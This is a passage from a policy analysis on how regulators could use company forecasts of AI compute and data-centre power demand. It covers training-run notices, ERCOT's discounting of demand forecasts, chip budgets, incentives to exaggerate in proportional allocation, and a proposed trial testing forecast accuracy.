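| Ranges with stated confidence | A very wide range says little | Apparently in no compute-reporting law |
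| Protection for honest error | Can shelter careless forecasts | US securities law, for statements to investors |

Deposits suit electricity because the customer gets a connection in return. An AI regulator that only wants information has nothing to offer in exchange, so it would have to rely more on checking forecasts afterwards.

### How much accuracy each use needs

Notice of a single training run can be quite inaccurate and still be useful. If Halden announces a run of 4 × 10^26 operations for 1 June and then uses 3 × 10^26 starting on 20 June, officials have lost nothing. A cancelled run wastes some of their preparation. The serious error is an unannounced run, which a duty to update the notice would address better than a more precise forecast. It helps that the company usually has the chips already and decides when to start, and that the six months the abandoned American rule looked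 ahead are well within the period for which companies place chip orders.

A five-year network plan has to predict how many megawatts will be needed and where. Errors in either direction are costly, but an unused line can still become useful if the area keeps growing. ERCOT discounts demand forecasts differently depending on their purpose. For planning in 2025, it counted 55.4% of officer-letter demand. To estimate its own fee income, it counted 20% and assumed a year's delay, because an overestimate would leave it short of money. For a site like Halden's, a network could build for 84 megawatts first and reserve land and equipment for the other 84 until the company signs a contract.

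A national chip budget sets how many chips a government will buy, subsidise or allow over several years, and it needs the most accurate forecasts. If market researchers can halve their estimates of 2030 shipments from one release to the next, a ministry should not fix a number of chips for 2031. It could instead set the budget in money or computing operations, buy in yearly instalments, and ask companies for firm forecasts for the coming year only.

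Forecasts are even less reliable when a government uses them to divide a fixed total. Suppose it allows 1,000 units of computing power and divides them in proportion to what companies claim to need. If Halden and a rival each need 600 and say so, each gets 500. If Halden claims 1,200 instead, it gets 667 and its rival gets 333. Both have a reason to exaggerate, so their claims soon stop reflecting what they need. An auction or a rule based on audited past use would avoid this, though the second option favours companies that are already large.

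### A test of companies' forecasts

A regulator could find out within a few years how accurate these forecasts are. Each January, a group of AI developers and data centre operators would state how many chips and megawatts they expected to use in one, three and five years, with an 80% confidence range for each figure. The regulator would keep the answers confidential and later compare them with meter readings and purchase records.

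The companies' forecasts would have to be more accurate than simple methods, such as continuing last year's growth rate or applying a Texas-style discount to connection requests. If they were more accurate one year ahead but not three, a law should require only the one-year forecast. Companies might forecast more honestly in a trial than when a connection or subsidy depends on the figure, so the trial could overstate how accurate their forecasts would be in those cases.

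Texas could provide evidence of the second kind much sooner. In 2025 ERCOT asked network companies which large computing customers they expected to connect by March 2026, and it now has the meter readings. If it compared the two and published the results separately for projects with contracts, officer letters and disclosed duplicates, it would show which of these best predicts whether a data centre will open on time and use the power requested for it.
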